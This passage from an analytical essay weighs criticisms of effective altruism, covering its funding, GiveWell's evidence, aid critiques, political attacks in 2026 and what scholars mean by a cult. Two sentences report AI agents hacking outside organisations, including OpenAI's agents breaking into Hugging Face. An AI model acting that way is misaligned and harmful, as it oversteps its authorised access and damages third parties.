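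Olvera mainly complains that the public judges effective altruism by its loudest minority, the wing of AI safety that thinks AI is more than 50 per cent likely to kill everyone. Most of the people she knows in the field work on narrower problems, such as computer chips, cybersecurity and export controls. MacAskill found the pessimists' best-known book disappointing. Olvera also suspects that some pessimists privately think the chance is smaller and express certainty to make people act.

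She is right that people can work on AI safety without expecting doom. But she estimates the number of pessimists from her own acquaintances, and her argument answers only part of the criticism. Critics who think the movement has become too concerned with AI can point to about half of its largest funder's budget, whatever the grantees believe about extinction.

### Does the money stay among members?

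Jacobin, an American socialist magazine, makes a harsher version of Gleiberman's point about who receives the donations. It argues that effective altruism, judged by where its money goes, mainly supports an insular subculture around the technology industry. It reports that 58 per cent of Coefficient Giving's grants in 2025, nearly $490 million of roughly $840 million, went to long-term and existential risk.

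That share is about right, although Jacobin used an incomplete database. *EA Grants Database*, the announcement of the database, explains that it gathers only what funders publish. Coefficient Giving puts its total for 2025 at over $1 billion, so the database missed at least $160 million. But Coefficient Giving's *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026) reports just over $400 million in grants to help people and farm animals, which leaves about 60 per cent of the total for everything else.

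Jacobin's contrast with the $150 million for global health is less fair. It leaves out work on farmed animals and housing, which make up part of the $400 million. It also uses one funder to represent the whole movement. In the same year, individual donors gave GiveWell $516 million, more than Jacobin says Coefficient Giving spent on long-term risks.

These figures also classify grants by cause, not recipient, so they don't measure how much of the money goes to effective altruists. Some recipients have close ties to their funder. Berger mentions in a footnote to his letter that his wife joined MATS as a research manager in December 2025. Coefficient Giving also encourages its strongest grantees to ask for more money, including for higher salaries. Other recipients came from outside the movement, such as Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, who received $10 million towards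 an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Coefficient Giving approved the grant 12 days after the first conversation.

Grants for cancer research go mostly to cancer researchers, and that alone doesn't make the field a racket. That charge would be much stronger if the work were useless to everyone else or if outsiders with better ideas couldn't get funding. At least one company outside the movement has wanted the work that the movement's grants paid for. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, one of the two main groups the company asked to investigate was Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory that has received tens of millions of dollars from Coefficient Giving.

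Jacobin argues that AI safety also fails the movement's own tests of neglectedness and tractability. It says the cause isn't neglected because Anthropic, which presents itself as a safety-minded AI company, is valued at around $1.5 trillion. But investors are mostly paying for the prospect of selling powerful AI, and very little of that money goes to safety research. Jacobin also says the cause isn't tractable because nobody has a reliable plan for making AI safe. But a problem can be tractable without such a plan if extra work makes a disaster somewhat less likely. Jacobin's stronger argument is that safety research often makes AI more capable too. Many effective altruists make the same complaint, and if they are right, some AI safety grants could do harm.

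### Money from Anthropic

The balance between causes could soon change much more. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimates that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). If the owners gave away a tenth of that each year, the annual total would be about $37 billion, over eighteen times what Coefficient Giving expected to give in 2026.

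Only part of this would come from people with any connection to effective altruism. The estimate combines both companies, and one of the two main channels for the money is the OpenAI Foundation, which is independent of the movement. Smith expects the other to be Coefficient Giving, which he describes as a favourite of Anthropic's executives. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2026 that all of the company's co-founders had pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth and its staff had pledged shares worth billions of dollars. But a pledge to give doesn't specify a cause. Berger denies that Coefficient Giving is "the Anthropic Foundation". He calls the future donors a "bunch of individuals" and says he has basically no idea how much they will give through it.

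Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and predicts that its listing will bring the movement billions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, now denies any link to effective altruism, according to a caption in eNCA, but the article says only that he distances himself from it. His sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, is married to GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic.

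Personal ties like these mean some of the money will probably reach the movement's causes, but they don't determine which ones. Even Berger, whose organisation funds much of the movement's infrastructure, told Smith that the label "has a lot of baggage". Many of his staff come from outside the movement. Donors from Anthropic could pay for AI safety, vaccines or cage-free campaigns without calling themselves effective altruists.

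## Does it do the good it claims?

Future donations can only do as much good as the programmes they pay for. The evidence that those programmes work is strongest in global health, where charities can count what they deliver and trials can test whether it helps. The evidence is weaker for farmed animals, and nobody can count results in the same way for work on existential risk.

### Lives saved

GiveWell (2021), on a page it last updated in November 2025, reports directing more than $1.45 billion to its current top charities between 2009 and 2024. It estimates that this money will save about 340,000 lives, or one for roughly every $4,300. The money paid for four programmes:

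| Programme | Delivered, 2009–2024 | Recent cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| Malaria nets | 101.2 million nets | $6 |
| Seasonal malaria medicine | 76.1 million children treated | $7 |
| Vitamin A | 142.2 million children given supplements | $2 |
| Incentives for vaccination | 1.0 million infants who would otherwise have gone without | $146 |

Nobody can count the children who would have died without the nets that charities hand out, so GiveWell estimates how many lives its grants save. It divides each grant by its estimate of what that programme spends to save a life in that place, then adds up the results. It has no separate estimates for grants from before 2020, so it assumes that those dollars did as much good as each programme's average dollar in 2021. GiveWell thinks its programmes have become less cost-effective over time. If so, this assumption makes the total too low.

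Randomised trials provide evidence for one part of the calculation, the effect of a programme on the people it reaches. A trial compares them with similar people who went without, so researchers don't have to guess what would have happened otherwise. In *Poverty is No Pond*, Wenar (2010) describes a Kenyan project that replaced school textbooks with flip charts. One analysis found that the charts raised test scores by 20 per cent of a standard deviation, and another found 5 per cent. A randomised trial then found no improvement.

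The rest is modelling, like most of the steps in GiveWell's estimate for nets in Nigeria. GiveWell also has to judge whether a trial's results apply somewhere else. Crary (2024) objects that aid experts knew long before effective altruism that a programme that succeeds in a trial may not work in real life. GiveWell would agree, and it explains on the movement's forum that it is funding a very large trial of malaria drugs because it has substantial doubts about how well they work in eastern and southern Africa.

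GiveWell usually estimates a grant's effect just before making the grant and doesn't revise the estimate, but it has begun to check some grants two or three years later. One check covered $120 million for New Incentives, which pays Nigerian parents to have their babies vaccinated. GiveWell had expected the money to prevent 17,000 deaths and now thinks it prevented 27,000, which lowers the cost per death prevented from about $7,100 to $4,400. The estimate improved mainly because the charity grew from 70,000 children a year to 1.5 million, and its costs per child fell. GiveWell can observe those costs, but it still uses a model to estimate the deaths prevented. The estimate includes prevented deaths from unspecified other causes, and GiveWell calls the number of these a major uncertainty.

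Different organisations' totals can also overlap. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) credits its past grants through GiveWell with saving over 100,000 lives. These can't be added to the 340,000, because both figures rest on GiveWell's estimates and many of the same grants. A similar problem came up in a forum discussion of Wenar's *Open Letter to Young EAs*. By one member's account, Wenar thinks donors should share the credit for saving a life with everyone else who helped. The member replied that donors should ask what would have happened without them. That is the right question for one donor, but a funder and a charity can both truthfully say that the same child would have died without them, so adding their totals can count that child twice.

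The total is therefore a careful estimate, not a count. If it were three times too high, the money would still have saved more than 110,000 lives. GiveWell estimates on its blog that its 2025 grants will save another 86,000 lives, counting only grants meant mainly to reduce deaths. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving raised its commitment for that year from $175 million to $1 billion. At the past average cost per life saved, $1 billion would save about 230,000 lives, but GiveWell expects that cost to rise as it runs out of the best opportunities.

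### Hens, and disasters that don't happen

Animal campaigners can point to changes in how companies buy eggs. The Open Wing Alliance, a coalition that campaigns against cages, reports that companies have kept roughly nine in ten of the cage-free pledges whose deadlines have passed. The alliance has an interest in a high figure, but US Department of Agriculture counts also show that the share of American laying hens living outside cages rose from about one in ten in the mid-2010s to about two in five by 2024.

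It is harder to say how much of this the campaigns caused. California and several other states have banned the sale of eggs from caged hens, which would have forced many farmers to change even without any pledge, although some of the same groups also campaigned for those laws. A count of hens also doesn't measure their suffering, since a cage-free hen may still spend her life in a crowded shed.

Work on existential risk has no equivalent of the hen count. Suppose researchers cut the chance of human extinction this century from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, which would be an enormous achievement. Humanity's chance of surviving would rise from 98 per cent to 99 per cent, making survival only about 1 per cent likelier (0.99 ÷ 0.98 ≈ 1.01). People alive in 2100 could therefore learn almost nothing from their own survival about whether the research had worked.

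Funders can count the researchers they have trained and the papers those researchers have written, but these counts only measure effort. Researchers can check some intermediate results, such as whether a safety technique stops an AI model from misbehaving in a test. They still have to guess how much such a result lowers the risk of extinction.

### Does aid do harm that its promoters leave out?

In March 2024 *Wired* published *The Deaths of Effective Altruism*, a scathing essay by the Stanford philosopher Leif Wenar. He had made the scholarly version of his argument in *Poverty is No Pond*, which begins with what he calls the Donor's Question: how will each dollar I give affect the long-term wellbeing of people in other countries?

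Wenar thinks donors can't reliably tell whether aid does the good claimed for it, because aid has many effects that evaluators seldom measure. Ethiopia received food aid every year in the decade after its famine of the mid-1980s, but on average fewer than 23 per cent of the households that were short of food got any. Much of what went to better-off families ended up on local markets, where it lowered prices and gave farmers less reason to grow food. In Kosovo, foreign agencies hired local teachers as drivers and translators. Aid can also strengthen corrupt officials, or let a government neglect its poorest citizens because foreigners will look after them.

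Wenar concludes that some aid probably makes some people worse off, even where it helps overall, and that it is very difficult for donors to estimate the overall effect of their giving. He takes no position on whether aid does more good than harm. He is criticizing Singer's pond analogy, in which the rescuer knows that wading in will save the child and hurt nobody. Wenar compares a donor to someone who pays strangers to rescue children from a lake, when the strangers can reach the water only by pushing through a crowded party on a pier without railings.

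Wenar used GiveWell as his test case. In 2009 GiveWell estimated that giving $820 to a charity that sold subsidised bed nets would save a life. It based the estimate only on the number of nets, the chance that people used them, the chance that a used net saved a life, and the budget. Wenar asked what would have happened without the charity. In Madagascar, UNICEF, the Red Cross and the health ministry were also distributing nets, so someone else might have supplied the same family.

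In his Wired essay, Wenar extended the charge to the whole movement. He complained that some people use malaria nets for fishing, and that GiveWell doesn't subtract the deaths its charities cause from the lives they save. He also attacked MacAskill's claim that giving $3,000 to a lobbying group, the Clean Air Task Force, would cut carbon emissions by 3,000 tonnes. According to Wenar, the figure came from a research assistant who had interviewed the group, its funders and some unnamed sources, then added his own guesses.

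### A case against one movement or against all aid?

Richard Pettigrew, a philosopher at Bristol, replied to Wenar on his own blog. *On Shallow Ponds and Effective Altruism* (Schliesser 2024) summarises the exchange. Pettigrew divides Wenar's argument into two claims, that GiveWell's charities have bad effects as well as good ones and that nobody can be certain which effects they will have. He thinks neither is a reason to stop giving. Most of the world's money is far from most of its poverty, so donors who helped only people they knew would abandon those who suffer most.

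The economist John Quiggin, writing as John Q (2024) in *Wenar on why you shouldn’t try to help poor people*, points out that a case like Wenar's could also be made against official aid, or against schools and social work in rich countries. He offers a deliberately pessimistic calculation. If the roughly $1 trillion of aid since the end of colonial rule had done nothing but raise African life expectancy by one year, it would still have bought a billion years of life at $1,000 each, and rich countries routinely pay $50,000 or more for an extra year.

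Harm to a few people can matter morally even when others gain far more. *Risky Giving*, a post on an Oxford University blog, responds to this objection with the case of a mother who drives her baby and her nine-year-old son six hours to Disneyland. The baby is too young to enjoy it and could die in a crash, but few people think the mother does wrong. The post argues that if she may impose that risk for a weekend of fun, a donor may surely impose a similar risk of economic harm to treat a hundred children for worms. Large donations are harder to judge, according to the post, because one might impose an unacceptable risk even for a proportionately larger benefit.

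The size of the harm also matters. In *Leif Wenar's The Deaths of Effective Altruism* (2024), a forum discussion of the essay, one member considers an attack on a charity's premises. If such attacks killed one person for every $100,000 donated, and the charity were responsible for every death, the cost per life saved, net of those deaths, would rise from $4,559 to about $4,780. If they killed two, it would be about $5,020. GiveWell says that it considers side effects, that most of Wenar's information was already on its website, and that parts of the essay were misleading or inaccurate. It also now adjusts for what other funders would have done, which answers his strongest point from 2010, though not with certainty.

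Derek Bowman, defending Wenar, replied to Quiggin that the essay expressly rejects the claim that aid doesn't work. Wenar compares donors to doctors, who prescribe drugs despite their side effects, and objects only to people who mention just the benefits. But if that is his only objection, GiveWell could satisfy him by listing more side effects, and it is hard to see why he called the essay *The Deaths of Effective Altruism*.

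His criticism of false confidence is better. Forum members who disliked the essay conceded the point about carbon emissions. One wrote that MacAskill and the movement "deserve the roasting on this one". Another defended the later work of the research group behind the figure, but recalled advising MacAskill not to rely on the figure. Unlike most charities, effective altruists say that they do more good than the alternatives, so they need better evidence than a charity that only asks for help.

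### The institutional critique

Some critics accept that nets save lives but think effective altruists neglect the laws, governments and markets that keep people poor. Philosophers call this the *institutional critique*. Amia Srinivasan (2015) gave an early version in *Stop the Robot Apocalypse*, a review of MacAskill's first book for the London Review of Books. She argues that effective altruists take the world as given and look for small improvements, which comforts people who benefit from the way things are. Mouser (2023), in *Mutual Aid as Effective Altruism*, calls this the "firefighter's treadmill", on which donors go from one rescue to the next without a long-term plan.

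Schliesser's example is South Korea, which was very poor half a century ago and became rich within a generation. He is fairly confident that foreign charity wasn't a main cause. He contrasts effective altruists with Jeremy Bentham's nineteenth-century followers, who also wanted to increase happiness but campaigned for education, free trade and representative government.

MacAskill replies that nothing in effective altruism rules out political change and that the movement has funded it. Coefficient Giving, under its earlier name, funded campaigns on criminal justice, housing and immigration in the United States. GiveWell looked into tobacco policy but chose to focus on alcohol, lead and the pesticides people use to kill themselves, because fewer funders were working on those. These grants refute the claim that effective altruists fund only charity, but they mostly support reforms within existing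 institutions and are a small part of the movement's spending.

In *The Institutional Critique of Effective Altruism* (2018), Berkey argues that effective altruists should, by their own principles, try to change institutions if that would do more good than buying bed nets. This defence doesn't depend on their past grants. A critic who disagrees must think that people should sometimes choose political reform even when it would help the poor less, which Berkey finds implausible.

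On this view, much of the dispute is about probabilities. Suppose a $10 million campaign would, if it succeeded, raise the incomes of 10 million people by 1 per cent for ten years. Under GiveWell's moral weights, where doubling one person's consumption for a year counts as 1 unit, success would be worth about 1.4 million units. Spending the same money on nets, at $5,000 per death prevented, would be worth about 232,000 units. The campaign is the better choice if its chance of success is above roughly 16 per cent. A donor can't tell from South Korea's growth whether any particular campaign's chance is close to that.

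Srinivasan anticipates this reply. She asks what the expected value of becoming an anti-capitalist revolutionary would be, and answers that calculating it would mean putting a number on a world unrecognisably different from ours. Berkey shows that effective altruists may support a revolution, but does not show that their methods could ever recommend one. But effective altruists assign numbers to AI catastrophes, which are about as hard to predict, so they can't dismiss political change just because it is uncertain. Iason Gabriel and Brian McElwee (2019) think the movement prefers either small benefits with strong evidence or enormous benefits with very weak evidence, and neglects political work that falls between the two.

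GiveWell's experience shows why the middle ground is difficult. After the United States cut its foreign aid, GiveWell and Open Philanthropy paid for advisers to help governments run their health services. Nick Laing, a forum member, guessed that between a quarter and three-quarters of such projects achieve nothing useful, a rate he thought was fine for risky work. But he was fairly confident that the organisations running them would report every project as a success, so GiveWell might never find out which had failed.

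### Who provides, and who decides?

Emily Clough, a political scientist, argues in *Effective Altruism's Political Blind Spot* (2015) that when a charity provides good services, people who might have pressed the government for better ones stop using the public system. Those who still depend on it may then get worse care. A trial that compares the charity's clients with a control group won't detect this harm if it appears elsewhere or years later.

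Effective altruists can accept Clough's argument without changing their principles, because they can weigh harm to public services like any other harm, but they may not have measured it. The worry is weaker for GiveWell's main programmes than for private schools or clinics, since health ministries usually help to distribute nets and New Incentives sends parents to government clinics. GiveWell adjusts for what governments would have spent, but that doesn't measure whether citizens expect less of their leaders.

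In *Effective Altruism and its Critics* (2017), Gabriel raises a problem about fairness. A donor can fund a programme for literate men in cities, who will easily escape poverty, or one for illiterate widows and disabled people in the countryside, who need help more but gain less from it. The reply that effective altruists are free to lobby governments doesn't address this problem. MacAskill's definition lets effective altruists give extra weight to the worst off, but GiveWell does this only in part. It counts a doubling of income equally for everyone, so an extra dollar counts for more when it goes to a poorer person, but it gives no extra weight to people who are disabled or hard to reach.

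Crary thinks the movement neglects politics because of its methods. Evaluators look for benefits they can measure and attribute to a donation, so they tend to favour helping individuals within existing institutions. She makes the same complaint about animal charities that improve conditions on factory farms but leave the industry in place. MacAskill can list political grants in reply, but her objection is to which projects look good in an evaluation before anyone makes a grant. The best answer to her would be a political programme that effective altruists chose by their usual methods and that clearly worked. The cage-free campaigns come close, since they changed the practices of whole companies, though she would say they changed too little.

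Jennifer Rubenstein, a political theorist, objects in *The Lessons of Effective Altruism* (2016) that the movement has a "hidden curriculum" teaching well-off donors to see themselves as rescuers and poor people as those they rescue. Berkey's defence doesn't answer this objection, because a programme could save the most lives and still give the people it helps no say. The poor people GiveWell surveyed in Ghana and Kenya had some influence over its moral weights, but they didn't choose the questions or the charities.

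Other critics say that the movement is complicit in injustice because it takes money from people who profit from an unfair economy and improves their reputations. Chappell answers that complicity matters only if it does more harm than good. If a banker's donations save a thousand children and his improved reputation delays a tax reform, one should compare the two effects. This is a good reply to critics who object to the consequences, such as Schliesser, who suspects that the careers people choose in order to donate may themselves harm the poor. Nobody has yet tested that claim. Chappell's reply won't persuade anyone who thinks that some money is wrong to accept whatever it could buy. MacAskill and Pummer's own definition is compatible with that view, since it doesn't specify which side constraints members must respect.

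## Who calls it a cult, and what would make it one?

Wenar and Crary ask what effective altruism does for the people it tries to help. Calling it a cult ought to be a claim about what it does to its members, but many people who use the word say little about them. Some mean that the leaders are hypocrites, some that the ideas are bizarre, and some that the movement has too much influence over AI policy, all of which could be true even if the members were entirely free.

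### Critics who know the movement

The philosopher Émile Torres published an essay called "Effective Altruism Is a Dangerous Cult" in December 2025, and another attack in September 2026. Torres had spent a decade as a transhumanist, longtermist and effective altruist, according to the online biography *Émile P. Torres*. Torres also wrote for the Future of Life Institute, a charity that works on dangerous technologies, and says that it threw them out and removed their articles after they turned against it. When a colleague said in 2019 that effective altruism was "the devil", Torres strongly disagreed, but largely agreed a few months later.

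In the September essay, Torres first discusses MacAskill's part in Bankman-Fried's career, then luxury among effective altruism's leaders. MacAskill told television viewers that he gave away half his income, but according to a whistleblower at a public relations firm, he had a budget of up to $10 million to promote his 2022 book. The charity Effective Ventures had bought a manor house near Oxford for $18.5 million. Torres compares the leaders to televangelists who live in mansions despite what they preach.

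Donors have good reason to resent a televangelist's hypocrisy, but they are free to stop watching, and luxury alone isn't evidence that leaders control anyone. Torres has fallen out with former colleagues and now relies on subscriptions to a newsletter that criticises the movement. That is a reason to check Torres's claims, but not to ignore them, since few outsiders know the movement as well.

A student gives a gentler account in Cherwell's *The ‘cult’ that recruited Oxbridge students… including me*. In 2022 the writer attended Leaf, a free ten-day summer school at an Oxford college that cost over £2,000 per participant to run. About a month after first hearing of effective altruism, the writer, barely seventeen, was at a conference in Berlin when somebody asked whether the movement was really a cult. Most of the group, which included civil servants and researchers, cheerfully agreed that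 there was something fanatical about it.

The student thinks people compare the movement to a cult partly because members have their own vocabulary and way of making decisions. They also encourage recruits to build their whole lives around the world's biggest problems. But the student is no longer formally involved, remains vegetarian, and is grateful for much of the experience. The student worries that many of the other recruits may have wanted only the essay prizes and free trips, which is almost the opposite of indoctrination.

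A 2024 essay in The New Atlantis, an American journal about technology and society, divides the movement into "Normie EA", which buys malaria nets, and "Weird EA", which has communes, ascetic rituals for junior members and privileges for leaders. The essayist finds it hard to read all the stories about the weird part "and not think: cult". Much of this evidence comes from the rationalist community, which the essayist treats as virtually the same as effective altruism. It includes four-day workshops at $3,900 each and writings on "The Way" of rationality.

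The essayist's more serious objection is that effective altruism has no stopping point, so members can decide they have given enough only by relying on some other moral outlook. This is a fair criticism of Singer's strong rescue principle, but not of MacAskill's definition, which leaves open how much anyone should give.

Venkatesh Rao, a blogger with many friends in both communities, has a similar worry but doesn't call them a cult. In *EA Safety*, Rao (2026) calls their moral reasoning "totalizing", though he thinks their aims are mostly good. In his view, they are good at saying they are 60 per cent confident rather than 80, but bad at doubting the model that produced the number.

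Some supporters are uneasy too. One forum member, who had believed in effective altruism's ideas for about eight years and still did, agreed with an outside critic that the movement was functionally a cult. An early follower of Giving What We Can complains in *The sad decline of effective altruism* that the movement has become "entangled with cults". This narrower claim could be true if small abusive groups recruited among effective altruists.

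Left-wing critics are more concerned with the donors. Torres argues in Truthdig's *Fraud, Lies, Exploitation and Eugenic Fantasies* that the movement makes rich people feel good about being rich. Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argues in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* that Silicon Valley's elite embraced it because it justified hoarding wealth. The charge of hoarding sits oddly with donors' promises to give most of their money away, though they may not keep those promises. Even if the critics are right, effective altruism would be a convenient ideology for the rich, which is different from a cult.

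### The attacks of autumn 2026

In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies called for slower development after AI agents had hacked outside companies. President Trump rejected the idea that AI would take over, calling the whole thing "a hoax". His administration argued that the safety movement's worldview would make the United States fall behind China (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). His officials and allies then began to attack effective altruism by name.

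The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Emil Michael, an under secretary there, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump, said organisations linked to the movement belonged to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that lobbies for tougher regulation. According to Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused effective altruists of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission. Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, describes an effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy.

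In *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings*, Shyam Sankar (2026) compared the movement's "doomsayers" to Lenin's vanguard, a small group of revolutionaries who thought their insight into the future entitled them to make everyone else comply. Sankar is a senior executive at Palantir, which sells AI software to the American military.

Journalists have used the word "cult". The libertarian magazine Reason titled a podcast *Is effective altruism really a doom cult?* (2026). eNCA reported that the New York Post called the movement a "wacky cult" and the Daily Caller called it "The AI Doomsday Cartel".

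A political adviser to Trump wrote a memo that circulated inside the White House, according to Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*. The adviser portrayed effective altruism as a fringe, cultish collective that prefers "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". The adviser also named Anthropic's Dario Amodei among the people who built the movement's network, and covered veganism, abortion and rights for digital minds. The AFP article on eNCA attributed the phrase "shrimp over families" to a White House memo, which is slightly misleading because the adviser doesn't work there.

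These attacks are mostly about priorities and political influence. A member who cares about shrimp may be mistaken, but she can come to care about them without anyone controlling her. The claim about influence has some basis, since funders linked to the movement have spent heavily on AI safety for years. But many industries and charities pay people to lobby for regulation, and critics don't usually call them cults.

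Several of the accusers also have something to gain. Forlini thinks that attacking effective altruism is a way to discredit wider anxiety about AI before it leads to legislation. In a *Politico* poll, 63 per cent of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. The hostility extends beyond Trump's supporters. A Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs were crazy and dangerous.

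In *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it*, Peter Singer (2026) replied that most people familiar with the movement's ideas support it, unlike Trump, and that its donations should save hundreds of thousands of lives. This is a good answer to people who say effective altruists care only about shrimp. But a group can be popular and do good works while treating its members badly.

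### Seven beliefs or one creed?

Torres and the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru coined the term "TESCREAL" for a bundle of seven outlooks that they think belong together:

- **Transhumanism** is the belief that people should use technology to enhance themselves, for example by living indefinitely.
- **Extropianism** looks forward to settling space and creating minds very different from ours.
- **Singularitarianism** is the expectation that humans will soon create a superhuman intelligence.
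- **Cosmism** is nearly the same as extropianism.
- **Rationalism** here means the community around LessWrong.
- **Effective altruism** and **longtermism** complete the list.

According to an interview in the online magazine Mindplex, Torres thinks these ideas are dangerous because so many very rich and influential people in technology have embraced them. Torres also calls the bundle of ideas a secular religion in which people build heaven for themselves. If Torres is right, effective altruists hold an all-encompassing creed even when they talk only about charity.

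In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan accepts part of this. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the rationalist community, wants to halt AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that slowing it down will cost lives. But both assume that human minds aren't unique, that AI will shape the future, and that our descendants should spread among the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who disagree about most things but take elections and free speech for granted. A label for the shared assumptions can help outsiders follow the argument.

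Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the beliefs as if they held them all. Many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to live forever or settle other planets. Some work on preventing pandemics and donate a fifth of their salary to buy malaria nets. Members call refusing to follow an argument to its strangest conclusion "getting off the crazy train", although Brennan admits that they struggle to explain why they stop where they do.

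Torres also relies heavily on thought experiments, such as whether a tiny cut in the risk of extinction could outweigh many certain deaths. Brennan replies that moral philosophers discuss repugnant cases all the time, and that Torres has little evidence that effective altruists act on these. They mostly raise money, advise governments and try to make a good impression on journalists, like any other movement. As for religion, Brennan points out that atheists have looked for meaning in improving the world since at least the *Humanist Manifesto* of 1933.

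Brennan wrote this for Asterisk, a magazine that grew out of effective altruism, so it isn't a neutral verdict. Brennan also concedes that rationalists and effective altruists are unusual among people who discuss moral philosophy because they act on some of its conclusions, so the argument doesn't fully remove the danger. But the criticism of the label is sound. Placing someone in the bundle doesn't show what that person believes, and since Yudkowsky and Andreessen share the bundle's beliefs, those beliefs clearly don't determine what someone thinks should be done about AI.

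### What scholars mean by a cult

"Cult" comes from a Latin word for worship, and scholars of religion long used it without implying abuse. In the 1970s and 1980s the sociologists Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge distinguished cults from sects. They defined a sect as a group that breaks away from an existing religion, usually to restore what its members see as the pure form, and a cult as a group that is new to its society, because somebody has invented it or brought it from abroad. Unlike churches, both are in tension with the society around them.

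This scheme is of little use for judging effective altruism. Stark and Bainbridge thought religion involves the supernatural, which effective altruism doesn't. Their distinction also doesn't depend on whether a group harms its members. And because tension depends partly on how hostile outsiders are, one post from the Defense Department could increase it without changing members' lives within the movement.

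In November 1978 more than 900 people died at Jonestown, the settlement in Guyana where Jim Jones had taken his followers. Barker (1986), in *Religious Movements*, reviews the research that followed and the rise of an organised movement against cults. The public came to associate the word "cult" with suicide and "brainwashing". Some parents paid "deprogrammers" to seize their adult children and argue them out of their beliefs, sometimes while holding them captive.

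Most scholars of religion now prefer "new religious movement" to "cult", partly because "cult" has no agreed definition. Calling a group a cult also judges it before anyone has looked at the evidence, and that judgement can be used to justify coercion. A few scholars keep the word because they think the neutral term hides real abuse. They have a point, but describing the abuse directly, for example by saying that a leader takes his followers' passports, is more informative than calling him the head of a cult.

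Researchers who studied controlling groups have described them in more detail. The psychiatrist Robert Lifton interviewed 25 Westerners and 15 Chinese who had been through "thought reform" under Mao's government. In 1961 he listed eight features of the environments that had tried to remake them:

1. *Milieu control*: the group controls what people hear, read and say to each other.
2. *Mystical manipulation*: leaders stage events that seem to prove the group's higher purpose.
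3. *Demand for purity*: members must strive for a perfection they can't reach, and feel guilty when they fail.
4. *Confession*: they have to reveal their faults, which gives others power over them.
5. *Sacred science*: the doctrine is beyond question and claims the authority of science.
6. *Loaded language*: stock phrases put an end to thought.
7. *Doctrine over person*: when people's experience conflicts with the doctrine, they must reinterpret the experience.
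8. *Dispensing of existence*: the group decides whose lives have value.

The private vocabulary that the Cherwell writer describes sounds like the sixth feature, but jargon isn't enough, since doctors and sailors have plenty of it. The test is whether people use a phrase such as "expected value" to start a discussion or to end one. Many of Lifton's Western subjects had also been in prison, so the same pressures may not work on people who can go home.

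The sociologist Janja Lalich studied how groups get members to obey without physically confining them. In *Bounded Choice* (2004), she compared Heaven's Gate, 39 of whose members killed themselves in 1997, with the Democratic Workers Party, a small Marxist group in California that she had belonged to for about ten years. She found four features in both: a charismatic leader, a belief system that promised total change, rules for behaviour, and social pressure to conform. Members still made choices, but only among options the group had made thinkable. Her study shows that a secular group can work this way, so effective altruists can't answer the charge of being a cult just by pointing out that they aren't religious.

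In 1974 the sociologist Lewis Coser described *greedy institutions*, which seek a person's whole loyalty and try to weaken competing ties to family, friends and other work. He wrote about the Jesuits, live-in servants, utopian communities and Lenin's party, among others. He looked at how much the party demanded of its members, whereas Sankar objects to a small group that wants to direct everybody else.

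Steven Hassan, a former member of the Unification Church who became a counsellor, turned ideas like these into the best-known checklist. It covers control of behaviour, information, thought and emotion. It helps families notice warning signs, but it has no rule for how many signs make a group a cult or how much each one counts. Armies, strict schools and demanding employers also show many of these signs in a mild form. Some sociologists of religion reject the theory of mind control behind the checklist. Hassan applied his approach to the president's supporters in *The Cult of Trump* (2019), and in 2026 Trump's allies called effective altruism a cult.

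### How well did "brainwashing" work?

If a group could take over people's minds, we couldn't trust members' own accounts of why they joined. The psychologist Margaret Singer claimed in *The process of brainwashing* that thought reform usually gives a group "almost limitless control" over its subjects for a time. She thought recruiters didn't need physical force because they could manipulate people through affection and guilt.

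Eileen Barker, a sociologist at the London School of Economics, tested this idea on the Unification Church, whose members outsiders called Moonies. Barker (2011) recalls that she first came across the church in the 1970s, when it invited her to speak at a conference. People said it brainwashed its recruits. She then spent nearly seven years studying it, attending its workshops and questioning members, former members, people who had decided not to join, and outsiders from similar backgrounds.

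Recruiters at the workshops never left guests alone and showered them with compliments. But of the people who attended a two-day workshop, only about 10 per cent joined for more than a week, and 4 per cent were full-time members two years later, according to a review in The Spectator (1984).

These figures are hard to reconcile with almost limitless control. Barker concluded that brainwashing couldn't explain why so many people refused to join or why so many members left by choice. In 1987 a board of the American Psychological Association declined to endorse a report on cults by a group that Margaret Singer chaired, because the report lacked scientific rigour. But the board also said it didn't have enough information to take a position on the question.

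Opponents of the church replied that 4 per cent was remarkably high. Only about 1 per cent of the audience at the evangelist Billy Graham's rallies came forward, and they went home to their families and jobs instead of becoming full-time missionaries. This is reasonable evidence that the church was good at recruiting, but it doesn't show that recruits lost their free will, any more than a salesman's success with a small share of customers shows that those customers lost theirs.

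A better reply is that Barker's figures measure how people join, while a group might apply its strongest pressure to keep them from leaving. The sociologist Benjamin Zablocki therefore proposed studying *exit costs*, meaning what people would lose by leaving. A woman might join a commune freely and find five years later that it owns her house and employs her husband. She can no longer leave easily, even though nobody has brainwashed her.

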